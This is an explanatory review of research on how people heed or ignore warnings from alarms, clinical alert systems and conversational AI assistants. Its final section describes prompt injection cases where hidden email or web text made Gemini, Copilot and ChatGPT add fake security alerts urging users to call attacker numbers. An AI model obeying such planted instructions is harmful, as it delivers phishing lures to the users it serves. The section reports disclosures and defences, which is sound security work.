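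Clinicians who make a judgment before seeing the advice have something to compare it with, but they can still follow wrong advice. Physicians in Chanda's study gave up right answers they had already written down. Alberdi's readers were told to study the films before looking at the marks, although some may not have done so. *AI Consilium* describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. That result concerns overall performance, so it doesn't settle whether judging first helps doctors reject wrong advice.

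Judging first can also make people stubborn. Chanda's physicians kept a wrong answer, or changed to another wrong one, in 36% of the cases where the model had offered the right one. Marta can rarely judge first, because she has no opinion about her account until the assistant's message arrives. She could form a partial view of her own by opening the bank's app and looking at her payments before she reads the assistant's explanation.

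## How do false alarms and missed warnings change later behaviour?

Marta's response to a warning depends partly on what happened after earlier ones. If her assistant has raised three false alarms this month, she may not open the fourth warning. If it has sent no warnings for two years and she has lost no money, she may have stopped reading her statements.

### What should each mistake change?

Meyer distinguishes compliance (acting when a warning comes) from reliance (carrying on as usual when none does). This distinction implies that false alarms should mainly reduce compliance, because they make warnings less informative, while missed problems should mainly reduce reliance, because they make silence less reassuring.

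The bank's fraud filter shows why. With the same symbols as before (b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate), the chance of a break-in when the filter sends nothing is

P(break-in | no warning) = b(1 − h) / [b(1 − h) + (1 − b)(1 − f)].

| Fraud filter | Chance of a break-in after a warning | Chance without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| As before (h = 95%, f = 2%) | 19% | 0.026% |
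| Twice as many false alarms (f = 4%) | 11% | 0.026% |
| Four times as many misses (h = 80%) | 17% | 0.10% |

If the filter raised twice as many false alarms, Marta should take each warning less seriously, but she would have no new reason to read her statements. If it missed four times as many break-ins, she should read her statements more often but take its warnings almost as seriously as before.

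### Testing the prediction

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students. Each student used a joystick to control a drifting ball while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge, and had to report when the gauge left a safe range. This happened in half of the 100 trials. Each trial lasted 30 seconds, and the first 20 trials were practice.

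Eight students had no aid. The others, in groups of eight, had an aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure. The researchers told them whether their aid was perfect and, if not, which kind of mistake it would make. After every trial, the screen showed whether the student had been right. The researchers later excluded one student in the miss-prone group for very poor tracking.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | False-alarm-prone aid | Miss-prone aid |
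|---|---|---|---|---|
| True alarms | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Students agreed with true alarms | – | 96% | 93% | 100% |
| Students agreed with false alarms | – | – | 35% | – |
| Students agreed with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |
| Students agreed with wrong silence | – | – | – | 5% |
| Response time when a true alarm sounded | 0.91 s (no alarm) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
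| d′ | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |

The misses had the effect Meyer's analysis predicts. Students with the miss-prone aid stopped trusting it when it gave no alarm, and caught 95% of the failures it missed. They still agreed with every true alarm and responded about as fast as students with the perfect aid.

The false alarms slowed students down but didn't make them ignore the aid. They took four times as long to respond to a true alarm as students with the perfect aid, probably because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms. They also reported a failure in about 8% of the trials where nothing was wrong and the aid was silent, so the alarms account for most of that 35%. Their sensitivity (d′) was one point lower than that of students with no aid, so they would have done better by ignoring the aid.

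False alarms also seemed to reduce reliance on the aid when it was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured how well students controlled the ball in the seconds before any alarm or failure. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm-prone aid, compared with 98 and 131 in the two groups without a faulty aid. The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded, but they apparently kept checking it. The average error with the miss-prone aid was 182, not significantly different from 243.

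Students may also have read the gauge early because they expected an alarm at any moment and knew they would have to check it. This would have been reasonable, since the false-alarm-prone aid spoke in 72 of the 80 test trials, always within the first 12 seconds. Dixon and colleagues considered this explanation but thought the slow responses counted against it. When the aid stayed silent, students agreed with it about as often as students with the perfect aid did, but the group had only eight students, with only eight silent trials each.

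### Studies that disagree

The experiment with blurred grids of digits provides better evidence that false alarms reduce reliance. In two groups, Wiczorek and colleagues made the green "no threat" cue correct 90% of the time. The red "threat" cue was correct 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students with the 95% red cue relied on the green cue, but those with the 75% red cue showed no measurable reliance on it. In the other two groups, changing the accuracy of the green cue had no significant effect on compliance with the red cue.

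Some studies find that false alarms damage trust more than misses, possibly because people notice false alarms more easily. Marta can find out within ten minutes that an alarm was false, but she may not discover a missed theft for months. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, points out that most studies with this finding used difficult detection tasks. In an earlier experiment that Müller describes, both kinds of mistake were easy to spot, and they lowered trust by similar amounts.

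But in the digit experiment, every picture came with a cue and students always learned the right answer, so misses were as visible as false alarms. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm. If so, any sign that a system is unreliable could make them stop trusting its all-clears.

Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, found that people can perform better with an alerting system that gives more false alarms. In two experiments, each with 12 student pilots, participants did a tracking task while an imperfect aid warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. The aid made as many misses as false alarms in the first experiment and four false alarms for every miss in the second, but it was about equally good at telling collisions from safe passes in both. The second group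 tracked better, with an average error of 245 compared with 274, and detected collisions better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89.

This doesn't directly contradict the result from Dixon and colleagues, because the aid with more false alarms also had fewer misses, so the pilots had good reason to rely on it when it was silent. About 70% of its alerts were true, compared with 56% for Dixon's false-alarm-prone aid. Wickens and Colcombe couldn't fully explain the large improvement in detection and warned against assuming it would continue with many more false alarms.

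In an experiment with 88 participants, more than in the other experiments, Chancey (2016) found the pattern that Meyer's analysis predicts. *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* reports that making a false-alarm-prone system less reliable reduced compliance but not reliance, while making a miss-prone system less reliable reduced reliance but not compliance. However, Stephen Rice found in 2009 that misses also reduced compliance somewhat when people searched aerial photographs for weapons.

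The evidence that false alarms reduce compliance is fairly consistent. They sometimes reduce reliance too, but this effect seems to depend on the task and the number of false alarms. Marta would probably answer her assistant's messages more slowly after a run of false alarms. It is harder to predict whether she would also start reading her statements more often.

### When nothing seems to go wrong

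A system that rarely makes mistakes creates a different problem. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while supervising an automatic system for detecting engine faults. The system caught the same share of faults throughout for some people, while for others it alternated between catching most of them and only about half.

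People caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability varied, but only 33% when its reliability was constant. The constant systems were no more accurate on average than the variable ones, so people seem to have relaxed because the system was predictable. This happened only when they were busy. When they had only the engine gauges to watch, they caught most of the faults even with a constant system.

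Faults were still fairly frequent in that experiment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested what happens when a system fails only once. About half of the people who also had other tasks missed it. Marta is in a similar position if her assistant misses one theft in several years, except that she may not be looking at her account when it happens.

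By contrast, Dixon's students caught 95% of the failures their aid missed. They knew it would miss failures, and it missed four out of every five. So people can catch the problems a system misses when they expect it to miss some, but they have little reason to expect that of a good system.

A more reliable assistant can leave its user better protected even if she stops checking for problems herself. Suppose one assistant catches 60% of problems and its wary user catches 95% of the rest, so together they miss 2%. If another assistant catches 99% and its user never checks anything, they miss 1%. If the second user wants to miss fewer than that, though, she can't count on noticing the remaining problems by chance.

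### Alerts that doctors dismiss

Hospital records show how people respond to warnings they see every day. When a doctor enters a prescription, the hospital's software may display an alert that the drug could interact with another one the patient takes. Doctors can often override the alert and prescribe the drug anyway.

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that clinicians override about 80% of drug-drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55% to 96%. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), an analysis of 16 studies, put the figure at 90%.

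Doctors also dismiss alerts about drug interactions that their hospital considers very dangerous. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* counted 38,409 "very severe" alerts over two years at UZ Leuven, a Belgian hospital. Doctors overrode 88% of them. Almost half of the "very severe" alerts were about patients prescribed two kinds of blood thinner, and doctors overrode 92% of those.

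These figures look like a cry-wolf effect, in which people respond more slowly or weakly after many false warnings. But a doctor may be right to override an alert. She may know that the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, or may already have arranged the blood tests the combination requires.

Studies that reviewed individual cases differ widely on how often doctors were right to override alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review of 23 studies, found that between 29% and 100% of overrides were appropriate. The figure was at least 63% in every study of drug-allergy alerts, but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug-interaction alerts. A more recent review by O'Sullivan and colleagues found that between 3% and over 90% of overrides were inappropriate.

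Whether 30% or 90% of overrides are appropriate matters much more than whether doctors override 80% or 90% of alerts. If doctors override 80% of alerts and 90% of those overrides are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss 8% of all alerts. If only 30% are appropriate, they wrongly dismiss 56%.

### Is it fatigue?

Researchers often attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, the idea that too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, wear people down until they stop paying proper attention. *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (Ray, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined how to measure alert fatigue, and that review used the number of alerts.

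Ray and colleagues propose identifying alert fatigue by looking for a lasting fall in appropriate responses from the same people's initial level. A high override rate alone could mean that doctors are tired of alerts, that the alerts are poor, or that doctors misjudge a particular danger. Fatigue would be a more likely explanation if doctors overrode all types of alert at similar rates.

Acceptance of one narrow alert shows no sign of such a decline. The alert appeared when a doctor prescribed a common type of anti-inflammatory painkiller to a patient whose genes slow the breakdown of those drugs. According to *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, doctors accepted 63% of 2,361 alerts, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted about 96% of the alerts for patients who had not taken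 such a painkiller before, but 40% for those who had. Doctors seem to have considered the patient's history, though some may have wrongly assumed that past use made the drug safe.

Bedside monitors produce many alarms, and *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reports estimates that between 72% and 99% of them require no action. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review, reports that 30 of the 48 studies that examined alerts found mainly negative effects. Staff sometimes ignored the alarms or deliberately switched them off.

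Even so, people in very noisy places respond faster to some alarms than to others. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) reports 396,011 monitor alarms over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. About 85% were technical alarms, such as those for a loose sensor. Staff typically confirmed alarms for severe problems after 11 seconds and alarms for less severe problems after 132 seconds.

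More alarms slowed staff down, but mainly for the less severe problems. For those, the typical response time rose by a second for every five additional alarms per hour, compared with every 128 for severe problems. Severe alarms kept sounding until someone confirmed them at the bedside, while the others could stop by themselves, so staff had more reason to hurry to the severe ones. Johansson and colleagues also couldn't tell which alarms were true. In interviews, one nurse compared the alarms to the boy who cried wolf, but some staff thought they and their colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones.

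### Do fewer alerts help?

Nine intensive care units in the Netherlands tested a system that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. The researchers randomly chose the order in which the units adopted it and included 9,887 patients. After adjustment for differences between patients and units, doctors gave 12% fewer high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations with the new system.

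The trial is good evidence for selective alerts, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the other alerts. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before the trial. Doctors in the other four went from no interaction alerts to a few relevant ones, which could have improved their prescribing even if alert fatigue didn't exist.

Cutting alerts doesn't necessarily make doctors accept the remaining ones. In the 2024 analysis, override rates stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts. Doctors may have needed time to regain trust, or the remaining alerts may still have been mostly irrelevant.

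Attempts to reduce alarms from bedside monitors have had mixed results too. Ferreira and colleagues describe one project that cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43% by adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing. In another study, the total number of alarms rose after nurses tailored the settings to each patient. Few studies measured what happened to the patients.

It is also unclear how much drug-interaction alerts help patients. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent. The odds ratio was 0.86, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.56 to 1.34, so the alerts could have prevented many of these interactions or none. Without better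 evidence on patient outcomes, a hospital can't easily tell whether removing an alert would make patients less safe or only interrupt doctors less often.

### Can one bad alarm spoil the others?

People who receive warnings from several systems at once could judge each system by its own record, or they could trust or distrust all of them together. Keller and Rice (2010) compared these possibilities in *System-Wide versus Component-Specific Trust Using Multiple Aids*. Participants did a tracking task while monitoring gauges, each with its own automated aid. When one aid was perfect and another was unreliable, participants treated the perfect aid much like the unreliable one.

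*Using System-Wide Trust Theory to Reveal the Contagion Effects* (2013) later applied the same idea to compliance and reliance in a simulated aviation task. "Contagion" here means that one aid's mistakes affect how people respond to other aids. This could help explain why hospital staff respond less well to useful alerts when they appear among useless ones.

But people can tell kinds of warning apart when the differences are clear enough. The Swedish staff responded much faster to severe alarms, which had their own sound. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports that "warning" alerts at one hospital stopped 54% of the prescriptions they flagged, while "reminders" stopped 1%. The hospital assigned different kinds of problem to each level, so the labels may not explain the whole gap. "Mandatory" alerts stopped 97%, but if doctors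 could not proceed without changing the prescription, that figure is weak evidence that they trusted the alerts.

An assistant that passes on warnings from many sources could make this spread worse. This is an inference, because the experiments used separate aids rather than a single assistant. Marta's bank is right nine times in ten and her cousin one time in ten. If the assistant passed on two warnings from the bank and 18 from the cousin, only 18% of them would be true. If Marta judged every warning by that combined record, she would ignore even the bank's, because freezing her account is worthwhile only when the chance that a warning is true is above 25%.

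Naming the source in each message might not fully solve the problem. The people in Keller and Rice's experiment could see which aid belonged to which gauge, but they still treated the two aids alike. Marta might do better, since she knows her bank and her cousin outside the assistant. Or her cousin's false alarms might lead her to think the assistant is too quick to warn, and so to doubt whatever it tells her.

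### Obeying one warning and ignoring the next

All the pilots in the engine-fire study followed a false warning, while doctors dismiss most alerts about drug interactions. But many of the radiologists in the mammography experiments followed wrong suggestions from a computer, so this difference doesn't mean that pilots are more trusting than doctors. The same doctor could dismiss most interaction alerts and still accept a wrong diagnosis from a program that is usually accurate.

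People who judge a warning by its source's record can act on false warnings and ignore true ones. Suppose Marta's bank sends her one fraud alert a year, and 90% of these are true. A shopping site sends her 50 security notices a year, and 2% are true. If she obeys every fraud alert and ignores every notice, she will, on average, act on one false alert every ten years and ignore one true notice every year.

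On the earlier figures, spending an hour to protect an account is justified if the chance that the warning is real is above 5%, so both habits are sensible. To avoid the remaining errors, Marta would need a way to tell which fraud alerts and which security notices are real, such as quickly checking the account.

The effort of responding probably matters too. A doctor can dismiss an alert with a click or two, but accepting it may mean choosing another drug and explaining the change to the patient. A pilot has practised shutting down an engine and expects to be blamed for ignoring a fire warning. Warnings from a system with many false alarms are therefore easiest to ignore when following them takes work, and warnings from a reliable system are easiest to follow when the user already knows what to do.

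People may still believe a warning from a source with a poor record. Dixon's students knew their aid raised false alarms, and nearly half of its alarms were false, but they still agreed with about a third of the false ones. Marta could likewise be slow to open her assistant's messages because so many have been wrong, but then believe a message without checking once she opens it.

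## Does a conversational assistant carry more weight than an alarm or a person?

Unlike a warning light, Marta's assistant explains what it found and answers her questions, and she already works with it every day. In experiments, language models change people's minds more often than a one-line statement or another member of the public does. But those experiments used quiz questions, and there seems to be no published experiment that gives people the same warning through an assistant, a plain alarm and a person.

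### Advice from a model that is always wrong

The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments that Jones and colleagues published in November 2026. Participants first answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was whether a billiard ball or a model of the Earth of the same size is smoother. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an "advisor", spending up to five minutes on each, and answered them again.

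The advisor was usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, a helpful advisor always argued for the right answer, a mixed one did so half the time, and an unhelpful one never did. On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant. Some participants got feedback, in which they saw the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how many participants switched to the advisor's answer on the fifth question.

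| Experiment | Advisor and feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Model, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Model, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | Model, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | Model, feedback | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Person, feedback | 51% | 45% | – |

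In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant had been unsure about, so switching answers was easy. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance in the first experiment. But 61% followed the advisor, even though they had just seen it get four answers wrong and rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7.

In the third experiment, the model always argued for the wrong answer on the fifth question, which participants had already answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. Without feedback, the model that had been wrong on every earlier question still persuaded 48% of people. The one that had been right on all of them persuaded 38%, a difference that could be due to chance.

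People without feedback did notice some of the errors. On the first four questions of the second experiment, they accepted 53% of the unhelpful advisor's answers when it disagreed with them, compared with 83% of the helpful advisor's. But on the fifth question they followed both advisors equally, so they could reject a false claim without concluding that its source was unreliable.

Marta seldom learns whether a warning was true. If she changes her password after a warning and loses no money, the warning may have been true or false. She would find out by checking, but deferring to a warning means acting on it without checking.

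### A conversation or a single line

The hints in the third experiment gave an answer without reasons. They persuaded 17% of people on the fifth question, compared with 42% for conversations. Each hint was labeled as coming from "The LLM Assistant", so this comparison shows the effect of conversation, not the difference between an assistant and an alarm. A hint is a lot like a phone notification. Marta might doubt a one-line notification but give in once she asks the assistant about it.

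People who talked with the model were more willing to follow it than people who got hints, but they also had more to judge and were better at telling when they should follow it. On the first four questions, when the advisor disagreed with them and they got no feedback, people accepted 81% of its correct answers and 48% of its wrong ones. With hints, they accepted 25% and 32%. The d′, a signal detection measure of how well people told correct answers from wrong ones, was about 0.9 for conversations and about −0.2 for hints, which means the hints gave people no useful way to tell them apart.

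This second benefit depended on what people already knew. Across the four experiments, when participants had been 90% confident, the model was about 17 percentage points more persuasive arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. At 50% confidence, the difference was about one point. Marta knows little about bank fraud, so she probably can't count on a false explanation sounding worse than a true one.

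Some of the model's success may have come from flattery rather than its arguments. Its odds of success were about two and a half times as high when it flattered the participant in its first message, but Jones and colleagues didn't vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade than others, though people who enjoyed thinking hard were slightly harder to persuade.

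### A model or another person

Jones and colleagues recruited adults online for the fourth experiment instead of psychology students. Some talked with GPT-5 and others with another participant. Across all five questions, people's final answers matched the advisor's 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human, including questions on which the advisor had agreed with them from the start. On the fifth question, where the advisor always disagreed with them, the rates were about 71% and 48%.

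The human advisors were a weak comparison for the model. They had no special knowledge and had to argue against their own first answer about half the time. Their typical message was 56 characters long, compared with 237 for the model. Even when arguing for a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the model. So the result doesn't show that Marta would believe her assistant over a fraud officer at her bank or her sister.

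A good record also helped the model far more than it helped human advisors. On the fifth question, a model with a perfect record persuaded 90% of participants, and one with a mixed record persuaded 55%. For human advisors, the figures were 51% and 45%. Participants thought the helpful people and the helpful models had made errors about equally often, but a good record raised reliability ratings only for the models. The human advisors' weak explanations may have offset the benefit of being right.

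The screen identified every advisor only as "an advisor". Nearly everyone who talked with the model thought they were talking with an AI, but so did about half of those who talked with a person. Among people who talked with a person, those who thought it was an AI switched answers about as often as those who didn't (51% against 47%). This suggests that the advisors' words mattered more than people's beliefs about who wrote them, although the researchers didn't assign those beliefs at random.

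People can also rate a model's advice highly without acting on it. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had people decide on a donation after talking with a model, talking with a person or getting no advice. Participants judged the model more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human advisors, but also more sycophantic. Yet donations didn't differ between the three groups. Since human advice made no difference either, people may have decided beforehand how much to give.

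### The same warning from three sources

The percentages from Jones and colleagues don't apply directly to warnings. Their participants faced no emergency and earned nothing extra for right answers. The researchers also instructed the model to argue for one side, whereas an ordinary assistant that makes a mistake may back down when the user objects. A warning is also meant to prompt action, and someone who half believes it can ring the bank instead of choosing between two answers.

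Two other studies come closer to comparing a conversational assistant with other sources of warnings, but neither isolates the assistant's effect. *A Generative AI-Driven Reliability Layer for Action-Oriented Disaster Resilience* (Lim, 2026) compared generic disaster alerts with AI-written recommendations in a study of 52 people. Those with the generic alerts reported more mental effort, 58.7 against 41.2 on a standard workload scale. But the AI messages contained personal advice that the alerts lacked, so the content could explain the whole difference. *APOLLO* (2024) compared phishing warnings written by a language model with a hand-written one and those of three web browsers, but it showed all of them as ordinary warning boxes in an email program.

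Das and colleagues cite an experiment that did keep the words the same. People read an ambiguous message and learned that it came from either ChatGPT or an adult. They made less effort to work out what it meant when they thought ChatGPT had written it, even though they rated its abilities highly. If Marta's sister wrote "You might want to look at your account today", Marta would suspect something was wrong, but she might take the same sentence from her assistant as a routine reminder.

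That needn't happen when the user expects alerts. In the drone experiment, one version of the assistant shortened alerts such as "drone 3, battery low" to "battery low" if the listener had reason to know which drone it meant. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as full ones, and detected more problems because the assistant had time to announce more of them.

Based on these studies, an assistant's explanation seems likely to make a warning harder to dismiss than a bare alarm, especially if the user asks about it. It is still unclear how such a warning would compare with one from someone the user knows and trusts.

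### Reasons to expect too much trust

In Jones and colleagues' data, trust didn't need time to grow, although one argument for expecting over-trust is that users gradually stop questioning an assistant because it is usually right. In the fourth experiment, the model persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with on the first question and 90% after four correct answers, which was not a significant rise. A fairer comparison, in which the model argued for true and false answers equally often, gives a rise from 74% to 90%. Trust mostly stayed high when the model had a good record but fell when the record was mixed.

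Ibrahim and colleagues argue that people may mistake fluent, confident language for reliable knowledge. Language models do often sound sure when they are wrong. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked models to answer exam questions and say how certain they were. When GPT-4o, now an old model, expressed near-certainty, it was wrong 15% of the time overall, 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin.

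Rathi and colleagues also showed bilingual people the start of a model's answer to a hard geography question, such as "I think it's...", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. This is close to the definition of deference used for warnings. People relied less on hedged answers, but they were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, where hedging is common, than in English. Earlier research cited in the paper found that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. So people can believe an assistant too readily when it leaves out the bank's "may", even if it doesn't add "definitely".

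Delegation is a third reason for concern. Marta had her assistant read her mail so that she wouldn't have to, and someone busy with another task may not notice a warning sign, as happened to users in *Are You Sure?* (2026). She may also let the assistant judge whether there is enough evidence to decide. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people almost stopped saying "I don't know" once they had AI advice, even though the advice was usually wrong. When they earned nothing for accuracy, people with the AI answered more questions than those without it but got fewer right.

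When participants were rewarded for accuracy, they asked for the advice less and said "I don't know" somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without AI. Marta has her savings to lose, so she may be more careful than the unpaid participants. But the most useful response to her assistant's message is often "I don't know yet, so I'll ring the bank", and these experiments suggest that people are less likely to say "I don't know" when there is an answer on the screen.

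### Does it help to express doubt?

An assistant that shows its uncertainty could, in principle, help users decide when to check its answers. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested this with 192 people who did not work in medicine. Participants answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a language model whose answers were wrong half the time. One group saw only the answers. The other three also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or shading on individual words.

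None of the displays made people more accurate. All four groups got between 62% and 66% of the questions right. People who saw shaded words agreed with the model slightly more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73% against 67%). People who saw scores for each step were less confident in their own answers, but they opened the linked sources for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group that saw only answers. They may have felt that reading the scores was a form of checking.

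The certainty an AI displays can also affect people more than it should. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI displayed high certainty and 5.6 when it displayed low certainty. Whether the advice was correct made a smaller difference, about 5.8 versus 5.7.

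Research on doubt expressed in words is mixed. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a finding that hedging made people less confident and less willing to accept an AI's answers, but no more accurate. Hedging therefore raised c, the amount of persuading a person needs, without improving d′. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a study with more encouraging results, in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers and worked better than an impersonal phrase such as "there is an uncertainty".

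An assistant's doubt can help users tell good warnings from bad ones only if it expresses more doubt when it is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that overconfident scores were one reason for their result. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports that Rechkemmer and Yin found that an AI's observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did.

### Reasons to expect too little trust

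People's general knowledge that language models make mistakes seems to be a weak defence against a particular wrong answer, though it might lead them to discount an assistant's warnings. Several participants in Villavicencio and colleagues' study said they checked answers because they had caught AI errors before, but the group that saw no uncertainty scores still agreed with 52% of the wrong answers. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, errors lowered trust in the advisor only when feedback confirmed them.

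People may be more resistant to accusations from an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether short accounts of events such as car accidents and missed deadlines were true. A supposed AI lie detector gave them a verdict on each account and a confidence level. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

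When the detector classified an account as a lie, people rated the account an average of 19 points more truthful than the detector had, on a 100-point scale. When it classified an account as true, they rated it only 5 points less truthful. They followed the accurate detector more closely than the inaccurate one, but still resisted its lie classifications, which made their judgments less accurate than the detector's. On a standard measure of how well ratings separate truths from lies, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the accurate detector scored 0.90 alone and the people using it scored 0.76. People using the inaccurate detector did no worse than the detector itself, so they lost little by rejecting its classifications.

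Loconte and colleagues also report that people moved further from the detector's verdict when it was more confident. This is weaker evidence, because the distance partly results from the scale itself. Someone who ignored confidence and always chose the midpoint would still be 5 points from a hesitant verdict and 45 from a very confident one. The gap between accusations and reassurances doesn't have this problem.

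The researchers suggest that people assume others are honest, worry about accusing someone falsely and overrate their own ability to spot lies. No group heard the accusations from a person, so the resistance may not be specific to AI. The accused were also all strangers, so the experiment doesn't show how people react when a machine accuses someone they know. Marta might believe that an unknown thief has her password but reject a warning that her brother has been taking money from her account, even if the evidence were equally good.

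People may also be less likely to follow a warning they didn't ask for, and warnings usually come unrequested. Loconte and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by von Schenk and colleagues in which people who chose to see a lie detector's prediction were more likely to follow its accusations than people who were shown one automatically.

Unrequested messages can be unwelcome for other reasons. In two studies of 761 and 571 working adults, *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (Harari and Amir, 2025) asked participants to imagine preparing a presentation for a client. An unrequested offer of help from ChatGPT made them feel less competent and independent than help they had asked for, which made them less willing to accept it. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026), students who found unprompted help from an AI tutor annoying were also less willing to accept such help.

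These were offers to help people with their own work, which can imply that they aren't doing it well. A message about a break-in implies this less, although one about a careless password might imply it strongly. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a small study of an AI helper in a game, four of ten players complained that it interrupted them, but they rarely objected to what it told them. Annoyance may therefore lead Marta to mute her assistant without making her doubt the messages she does read.

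## What happens when an attacker plants the warning?

An attacker can write a false warning and get an assistant to deliver it. The usual method is prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the assistant in text it reads, such as an email or a web page. Language models often fail to distinguish the material they should summarise from instructions about what to write. If Marta's assistant makes this mistake, a stranger who knows only her email address can control part of what she reads in its summaries.

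### A false alert in Gmail

Gemini, Google's assistant, can summarise emails in Gmail. Figueroa (2025) disclosed in *Phishing For Gemini* on 10 July that attackers could misuse these summaries. An anonymous researcher had reported the flaw to 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that rewards people for finding weaknesses in AI systems. The researcher showed that an email could contain text that Gemini would read but the recipient wouldn't see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini wrote one and then added a security warning in the attacker's words. In the demonstration, the recipient would read that someone had compromised her Gmail password and that she should call a telephone number. The email needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter would have had little to detect.

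Google told Fox News that it was introducing updated safeguards. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) listed other defences, such as removing suspicious links from summaries. But much of that list seems to come from a post Google (2025) published in June, before the disclosure, so it doesn't show that Google had fixed this flaw. Removing links also wouldn't remove a phone number. A week after the disclosure, *Hackers Can Hide Malicious Code in Gemini's Email Summaries* (Johnivan, 2025) reported that neither Google nor 0DIN had seen a verified case of anyone using the trick on real users.

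Other companies' assistants had similar weaknesses. In January 2026, the security company Permiso told Microsoft that it could make the Copilot assistant add false security alerts to email summaries. According to Permiso's *Co-Pilot, Disengage Autophish*, Microsoft finished distributing a fix on 11 March. Before the fix, Outlook's summary button sometimes refused to process a suspicious email, while Copilot in Teams was the most likely to repeat the attacker's text. A user whose request failed in Outlook might then have tried Teams. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* describes a related weakness, disclosed by Permiso in May 2026, that let a web page add fake warnings to ChatGPT's summary of it.

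Google now treats these attacks as a continuing problem. Gavish (2026), writing for the company in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, says this is not "the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Gavish reports that attacks on Gemini succeed less often than before, but gives no figures. According to a Google help page, Gemini may now refuse to summarise a suspicious email, or may summarise it without the malicious part, and it warns the user about the risk.

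Attackers seem to be experimenting with prompt injection but not yet using it much. Google searched an archive of the public web for instructions aimed at AI systems and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and other fairly harmless uses. The malicious ones were crude, although detections of them rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The archive doesn't include email, which was the route of attack in the Gemini case. Steve Wilson, quoted by ReversingLabs, had not seen evidence of "a routine, large-scale email attack technique yet."

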